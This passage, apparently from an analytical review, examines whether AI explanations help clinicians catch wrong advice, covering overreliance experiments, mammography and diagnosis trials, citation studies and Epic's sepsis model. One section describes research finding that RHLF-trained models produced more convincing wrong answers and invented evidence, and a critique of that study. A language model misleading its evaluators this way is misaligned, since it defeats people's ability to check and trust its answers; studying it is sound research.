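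The difference matters a great deal in medicine. Suppose the antibiotic software recommends a reduced dose of levofloxacin because the patient's kidneys clear drugs slowly. Its rationale shows a standard estimate of kidney function for a man aged 80 who weighs 60 kg and has a blood creatinine level of 2.0 mg/dl:

(140 − 80) × 60 ÷ (72 × 2.0) = 25 ml per minute

The doctor can find the three figures in the chart, repeat the calculation and look up the dose for that result in the drug's labelling. If the software used an old weight of 90 kg, she can see that too. Her check would be just as good even if the software had guessed the dose and added the calculation afterwards.

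Now suppose the rationale attributes the illness to bacterial pneumonia, rather than a virus or heart failure, because the patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray. The doctor can confirm all three findings, but each fits more than one illness. To check the conclusion, she has to weigh the findings against one another and against anything the rationale leaves out, which amounts to making the diagnosis herself. Checking the choice of antibiotic is more like checking the diagnosis than checking the dose, because the laboratory may take days to identify the bacterium.

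Even when checking an explanation can confirm an answer, finding an error in the explanation may not show that the answer is wrong. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another path may still lead to the same exit. Likewise, a doctor who finds a false statement in the rationale doesn't know whether levofloxacin is the wrong drug, so she may be rejecting good advice if she rejects it for that reason.

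Fok and Weld also object to judging reviewers by outcomes, as *c* and *m* do. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time, they consider it sensible for the person to follow the system even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would judge the person by whether they relied on whichever was more likely to be right. That is a fair standard for a doctor's conduct, but to meet it she needs validation results that show how often the software is right, and for which patients.

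### When people bother to check

Some experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people who had to find the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers argue that people choose, perhaps without realising it, between checking the suggestion and following it, and that they check more often when checking is easy or a mistake matters more.

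When the researchers highlighted the suggested path, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone. The highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help in mazes of any size because they took so much effort to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

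In an exploratory comparison, 15 people saw the suggested path turn blue where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. So people reject bad advice if the error is obvious enough. But software that could find the wall could have avoided it, and a program that recommends antibiotics can highlight a mistake in its own argument only if it can already detect that mistake.

The maze studies also guaranteed one of the four assumptions behind inspection, that a fault appears in the explanation, because the path to every wrong exit crossed a wall. The studies are good evidence that people will look for such a fault if looking is easy. But a paragraph of medical reasoning is probably closer to the written directions than to the highlighted path in how easy it is to check, and a doctor on a full ward has strong reasons to check but little time.

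In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw language-model answers with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
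|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

People shown only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of an earlier group could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more natural. The low ratios are therefore weak evidence about ordinary questions, but the rows can still be compared with each other. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Sources made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, as we would expect from Fok and Weld's argument, since a source gives the reader something to check.

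Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the sources' benefit. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. A product that cites sources beside a fluent argument may satisfy a disclosure rule while the argument discourages doctors from opening those sources.

### Which faults readers notice

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the model answered yes, then said the country had 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, or about half. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so a careful reader could have treated any contradiction as proof of an error. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only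 three questions had contradictory explanations, so some of that difference may come from the questions themselves.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted faults on purpose. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step judgment of whether the conduct was morally acceptable. Some chains of reasoning were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, participants said yes for:

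- 15.5% of the sound chains;
- 39.4% of those with a missing step;
- 69.0% of those with a contradiction;
- 66.3% of those with an invented detail.

Most of these people missed the omissions even though they were asked a direct question. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common fault in model reasoning that hadn't been tampered with. The drug reaction in the scanned letter would be such an omission, and a doctor couldn't find it by looking for conflicting statements.

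Noticing a fault didn't always change people's minds much, either. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the model's verdict was 4.21 after sound reasoning, 4.00 after an omission and 3.52 after a contradiction. The drop may be larger on questions that aren't moral ones, since people can reasonably agree with a moral verdict while rejecting the argument for it.

The researchers also varied the tone by adding phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". The odds that a participant would report an error were about 40% lower with confident wording than with neutral wording, but participants' agreement with the model and trust in it didn't measurably change. Surveys of users' trust would therefore have missed the effect. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that people can mistake polished style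 for reliability, because language models' fabrications are as fluent as their factual statements.

### Language models as reviewers

A hospital short of time might ask a second language model to review the first one's advice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models as reviewers of an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one, such as the price limit. The researchers kept the recommendation and the customer reviews the same and changed only the assistant's account of how it chose. The accounts ranged from nothing to a long list of checks, including a claim to have verified the requirement that the recommendation broke.

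The models caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the assistant's account of its steps was, but some rejected many more correct recommendations when the account was longer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rejected 58% of the correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Google's Gemma 3 went from 37% to 58%. Two Claude models from Anthropic changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Across all five models, the ability to tell good recommendations from bad, measured by *d′*, hardly changed, but the threshold for accepting any recommendation rose.

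Part of the problem was that the models couldn't always tell which restaurant a customer review described. Adding a label to identify the restaurant cut Qwen3-Next's rejection of correct work from 96% to 65% under the most elaborate account. But even with labels, three of the models rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer. A hospital couldn't filter out these mistakes by using the reviewing model's reported confidence, either. Qwen3-Next reported almost the same confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

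The reviewer could always see the evidence against each bad recommendation, which makes its near-perfect detection less reassuring. A model reviewing the levofloxacin advice might well flag an allergy listed in the same record, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would raise the possibility of one that the record left out. When the evidence is complete, the reviewer could also work without the first model's rationale, which added only false alarms here.

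### Training on human approval

Training could also remove the warning signs readers now have. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training could reward the model for sounding right even when it is wrong.

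Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but acceptance of wrong answers about the passages rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one method of scoring answers, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Acceptance of faulty programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, although the judges spent slightly longer on them.

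Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending another, which gave readers good reason to doubt it. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The training had in effect removed the kind of contradiction that helped some of Kim and colleagues' participants.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with this experiment. In their full critique, on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, they report that the training program cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from them, and that the scoring model never received the passages. As a result, the language model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the scoring model could reward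 little except how convincing an argument sounded.

When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for one of the two scoring methods and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They no longer saw scores improve while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the experiment with human judges or retest the programming task. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they object that the original study doesn't show how strong that incentive is in normal training.

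The original results are still useful as a warning about training that rewards persuasive answers when nobody can tell which answers are correct. Medical training data could easily include such cases. For example, someone rating the argument for levofloxacin before the laboratory has identified the bacterium can check the patient's details and the cited guideline, but can otherwise reward the argument only for being convincing.

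## What clinicians do when wrong advice comes with reasons

Doctors might catch errors that lay readers miss because, unlike most people in those experiments, they are trained in the subject they are judging and can compare a recommendation with the patient's chart or scan. Researchers test this by giving clinicians advice that is wrong in some cases and observing how they respond.

### Wrong grades on mammograms

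Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which helps doctors decide what the patient needs next. In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from a simulation that appeared to be a new AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

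Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. They had been reading mammograms for almost eleven years on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, but there were only five of them. The beginners averaged five months, and their median ratings were nine out of ten for the system's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill. It was quite reasonable for someone with those beliefs to defer to the system just after seeing it give ten good answers in a row.

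The radiologists were given no written reasons, but they did have a kind of explanation. The picture captions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show a heat map, a coloured overlay on the image that the radiologists could switch off. The experiment did not compare readers with and without the heat map, so we can't tell whether the map made the wrong grades more or less convincing.

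The radiologists also never graded mammograms without the system, so the drop of 60 percentage points among beginners compares good advice with bad advice, and some of it probably reflects how much the good advice helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that no patient's care depended on the answers and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than clinicians would see from systems in use. This error rate means the experiment exaggerates how many mistakes such a system would cause in a year. But radiologists may be no better at resisting a single wrong suggestion in practice, because a more reliable system would give them less reason to doubt it.

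Software can also mislead by failing to mention something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts, while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But it measured errors of omission, and displaying reasons offers little protection against these because the software gives no reasons for a cancer it hasn't detected.

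Wrong advice also misleads physicians when they think it came from a person. In another experiment in the same review, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Explanations drawn on images

Dratsch suggested several safeguards, including teaching users about the system's reasoning, when RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, announced the mammography results. Later that year, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and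 judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

Participants assessed two cases without AI as a baseline, HealthDay (2023) reports. Six other cases came with predictions, some from a standard model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately made biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations highlighted areas of the patient's chest X-ray. The table gives the change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points, from the baseline of 73.0%.

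| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by about two points, which could easily be chance. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

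Later research gives little reason to expect more from this kind of explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study, one of the few it rates as having a low risk of bias, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three steps. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and an explanation that highlighted parts of the image. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

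In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped clinicians, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so the gain may only reflect greater agreement with the software. A 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the risk. Explanations written by a language model increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

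A highlighted X-ray is also a rather poor rationale. It can show a doctor that the model relied on the lower left lung, but not whether the model interpreted a shadow there as infection or as fluid from heart failure. With written reasons, she at least has a claim she can dispute.

### Physicians trained to question the model

A hospital could train its doctors to read a language model's written advice critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

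The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians, the control group, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

The trial's registration, which the listing site Syfrah (2025) reproduces, describes the recommendations as differential diagnoses, or lists of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. It doesn't mention whether they included reasons for each condition. The trial is therefore good evidence about the effect of wrong advice from a fluent system, but weaker evidence about the effect of showing reasons.

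Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The control group averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The control group also chose the best diagnosis more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 percentage points for the overall score and 18.3 for the best diagnosis. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) combines the results on these two measures when it states that the physicians lost 14 to 18 points.

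Those averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average loss across all six. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger still for physicians who read the flawed advice.

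The trial shows that 20 hours of training still left physicians open to serious errors, and a busy hospital would probably struggle to offer that much. But the comparison is again between bad advice and good advice. No group worked without the model, so the trial doesn't show how much worse the flawed advice was than none. As Sánchez points out, there was also no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse, so the trial doesn't show that training is useless.

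The scoring required every physician to write down the findings that supported and opposed each diagnosis. This is close to the independent review described in Criterion 4, yet physicians who received flawed advice still did worse, which makes the result more worrying for a rule based on such review. In the follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showing estimates of the advice's accuracy beside it raised scores by 7.6 points.

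### A chain of thought for radiologists

The strongest evidence that displayed reasoning helps clinicians comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a series of image puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words, with no time limit.

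The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

- 24 worked without a language model;
- 24 saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation;
- 30 saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification;
- 23 saw a chain of thought that led to a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the model's chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without the model (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors.

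If that is right, it gives defenders of independent review the evidence they need, but the 12.2 points include the benefit of having any advice. Comparing against the bare diagnosis is a better measure of the reasoning's effect. That difference is 7.2 points, with a confidence interval that starts at 0.3.

The two groups also received different advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations. It got 80% of the 20 cases right with a chain of thought and 75% without one, so the radiologists who saw the chain of thought had one more correct diagnosis to accept. The next table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the list, only the model's first choice counts.

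| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Right diagnosis, sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Seeing a chain of thought did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. They followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with a chain of thought, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time when it didn't, depending on whether the few words that came with it were sound. The likelihood ratio was about 3 in both groups.

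A rough calculation from these rates suggests that more than half of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from one additional case that the model got right with a chain of thought. Without a chain, the model was right in 15 of the 20 cases, and radiologists gave its answer in about 89% of those, or 13.3 cases per radiologist. With a chain, it was right in 16, and they gave its answer in about 92%, or 14.7 cases. The difference of roughly 1.4 cases in 20, or 7 percentage points, accounts for nearly the whole advantage.

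The improvement is worth having, since the patients in those cases would have benefited. But it came from better advice and clinicians' slightly greater willingness to accept it. A hospital could get the better advice by asking the model to reason step by step and hiding the reasoning from clinicians.

The radiologists also don't seem to have based their decisions on the quality of the reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it slightly more often if the chain of thought contained errors (94.0%) than if it was sound (90.8%). This small difference may be chance, but if they had been reading the reasoning carefully, they should have accepted the diagnosis more often when the reasoning was sound. They still rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, with or without a chain of thought, probably because they looked at the scan.

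Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways to separate the effect of the explanation from other differences between the groups. In one analysis, which accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the chain-of-thought group's odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times those of the group shown only a diagnosis. This is the paper's best evidence that the reasoning itself helped. The benefit could have come from radiologists accepting more good advice, even if they caught no more bad advice.

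Another analysis kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were either correct for all three groups or wrong for all three. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with a chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. The researchers found no significant benefit from the chain, but the percentages and group sizes imply that only eight of the 20 cases remained, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Because the radiologists were right so often, the model was probably right in all eight cases, so this analysis is unlikely to show anything about how radiologists handle wrong advice.

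The advantage over the bare diagnosis also shrank to 2.5 points when the researchers adjusted for how long the radiologists took and how much text they read and wrote. That adjustment may be too severe, because if reasoning helps by making doctors slow down and think, removing the effect of time removes part of the benefit.

The list of five did worst, with radiologists following its first diagnosis 63.3% to 80.0% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong. This conflicts with the FDA's 2022 view that a single answer is riskier than a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage doctors from considering a sixth. The model's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and only four with the chain of thought, so the list's wrong answers may simply have been more tempting. Four cases is also a very small sample of the ways a chain of thought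 can be wrong.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A citation lets the doctor check the software's claim against a text the software didn't write. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system called CORA to study how physicians use citations. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, writes an answer using the passages it finds, and cites them.

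In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, in which the software had highlighted relevant sentences. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and one getting worse. Across 736 decisions, they changed a wrong answer to a right one 110 times and a right answer to a wrong one 23 times.

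The citations helped distinguish CORA's right answers from its wrong ones. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. The published percentages imply that at least two of the three found a supporting passage for 143 of the 168 right answers (85%) but only 11 of the 24 wrong ones (46%). A physician who distrusted every answer without apparent support would therefore have avoided about half of the errors but missed the rest, which appeared to be supported.

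The physicians' final answers show both sides of this.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own correct answer when nothing seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question, and that the physicians did not reliably notice the difference. The antibiotic software could easily create this problem. A guideline passage that recommends levofloxacin for adults with pneumonia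 looks like good support for prescribing it, even if another line in the patient's record makes it the wrong choice.

The most alarming result comes from small samples. The confidence interval is 17.2% to 52.6% for 8 of 23, and 79.2% to 100% for 23 of 25. These intervals are far enough apart that chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. Physicians rated each passage after seeing CORA's answer, and the less sure a physician was of her own choice, the more generously she might have read the passage. In that case, her confidence would explain both the rating and the decision, and the citation might have had little effect. The researchers told participants to judge support separately from correctness and repeated the instruction above every rating,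 but people may not be able to do that. The researchers suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only concern the same topic, or contradict them.

The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much of the 11.8-point improvement the citations produced. Some of it may have come from the physicians thinking about the question a second time. The physicians using CORA did no better than CORA alone.

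The software made inspection more likely than usual, because physicians had to rate every cited passage before they could continue. On a ward, nobody makes them open the source, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues most people never clicked a link. The physicians also couldn't see the names of the guidelines or the textbook. A well-known name might make a doctor even more likely to accept a passage that doesn't settle the question.

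### Why the results differ

In these experiments, good advice usually helped clinicians, and wrong advice misled many of them, including specialists. Only Jabbour and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce this harm by comparing wrong advice with and without one, and neither found that the explanation clearly protected clinicians. The large differences in the other results have several possible causes.

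The type of rationale matters, but what the clinician can compare it with may matter more. The radiologists diagnosing the image puzzles had the scan in front of them, and they rejected most wrong diagnoses whether or not they saw a chain of thought. The physicians using CORA had the cited passages, which could seem to confirm a wrong answer. A doctor choosing an antibiotic is often in a worse position than either group, because the best evidence, the laboratory culture, may not exist yet.

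The studies also differed in how often the advice was wrong and whether the researchers planted the errors. The advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, half of the cases in one of Qazi and colleagues' groups, and about one in eight of CORA's rated answers. Dratsch and colleagues and Qazi and colleagues planted their errors. GPT-4 and CORA made their own, which are better evidence about real software. Planted errors can fall on easy cases, where a competent doctor should notice them. Real errors may be more likely to fall on cases that doctors also find hard. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. Doctors may therefore find the software's most likely errors especially hard to catch.

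Lack of time doesn't explain very well why clinicians in these experiments followed wrong advice. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' experiment had an average of more than twelve minutes for each case, and the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' could take as long as they liked. Errors would probably be worse in a real emergency.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases or image sets. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. A written case gives the doctor facts that someone has already selected, and no real patient is at risk. In practice she can ask the patient another question, order a test or see whether a fever comes down, any of which might reveal a mistake. But she also has interruptions and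 other patients, and she may have used the software for months and found it nearly always right.

Doctors in practice may be less easily influenced than the experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. Physicians who had the chatbot's help wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not. This suggests that physicians weren't copying wholesale, but the comparison could have missed a few patients for whom the chatbot was wrong and the physician followed it.

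Doctors can also ignore good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to benefit from much of the help the model could have given them, but the trial didn't establish why.

The best evidence from practice comes from breast screening. Sánchez reports that a Swedish trial randomised more than 105,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which AI supported the radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women (98.5%). So although planted errors badly misled radiologists in the laboratory, radiologists did better with a real system in a screening programme.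 The trial tested the software and radiologists together, and did not measure whether anything the software displayed as a reason contributed to the result.

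## What validation finds that a rationale cannot, and the reverse

No radiologist in the Swedish trial could have learned from her own patients, or from an explanation of a single mammogram, that AI was helping to find more cancers. Much of what a hospital needs to know about a tool likewise can't be learned from individual cases or explanations of them. But some dangerous faults don't make the test results look bad, and researchers have found a few of these by inspecting the model.

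### What validation measures

The share of wrong recommendations is only the simplest result. Suppose the antibiotic software has to judge whether a patient's pneumonia comes from bacteria that resist the usual drugs. With laboratory results for enough past patients, an evaluator can measure:

- sensitivity, the share of patients with resistant bacteria whom the software identifies;
- specificity, the share of patients without resistant bacteria whom it correctly leaves on the usual drugs;
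- calibration, or whether its probabilities match what happens, so that a drug works for about 90 of every 100 patients for whom the software predicts a 90% chance of success;
- results by subgroup, for example in patients with kidney disease;
- results at a new site, meaning a hospital whose records the developer didn't use;
- drift, a change in any of these over time, perhaps because local bacteria have become resistant or the developer has updated the model.

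All of these are facts about groups of patients, and a rationale concerns one patient. Suppose the software is wrong for 15% of patients with kidney disease and 3% of everyone else. If a quarter of the patients have kidney disease, it is wrong for 6% overall, which matches the sixty errors in a thousand from the earlier example. About 38 of those sixty errors affect patients with kidney disease.

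A doctor reads the software's rationales for two patients, one of whom has kidney disease. Both cite a fever, a cough and a recent hospital stay, and the rationale for the patient with kidney disease adds that the dose is lower because the kidneys clear the drug slowly. Both rationales are sensible and may be faithful, but she cannot learn from either that the software fails five times as often for patients with kidney disease.

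She would learn this only slowly from experience. If she treats ten patients with kidney disease, there is about a 20% chance that the software is right for all ten (0.85¹⁰). She may also fail to recognise an error, because some patients recover on the wrong drug. An evaluator with records for 250 such patients could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points.

A rationale can occasionally reveal the cause of such a pattern. If it shows a dose formula that is wrong for failing kidneys, a specialist might notice the mistake in a single case. She still wouldn't know how many patients it had harmed, or whether it explained all of the extra errors.

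### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the health record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

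Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. The published figures imply the following counts at the hospitals' alert threshold.

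| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552) and its specificity 83% (29,775 of 35,903). Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Doctors also learned little from the alerts, since only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

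A clear rationale with every alert could not have revealed these figures. A rationale citing a fast pulse and a fever would have been accurate for many of the 6,128 patients without sepsis. Doctors would have had no rationale to read for the 1,709 patients whose sepsis the model missed.

Epic had not misreported its results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. A hospital that buys a tool sold without FDA review may have only the developer's performance figure and could easily overlook choices like these.

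According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the hospitals had set a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more than 67% of the cases, and it wouldn't have changed the AUROC. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could see its full formula and inputs.

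That reply makes the model a good test of what inspection can do. The first version was a regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Someone with the formula could have followed every step of the calculation but not worked out that the model would miss two thirds of the cases in Michigan. But the inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection, so a careful reader might have asked whether the model was largely following the doctors.

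University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of a sepsis prediction model in 77,000 patients. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% with scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

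The same formula also worked better in some hospitals than in others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so a few hospitals may have matched the performance Epic reported. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

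In 2022 Epic released a second version that combines many decision trees. Each hospital can fit it to its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the model was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases.

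| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
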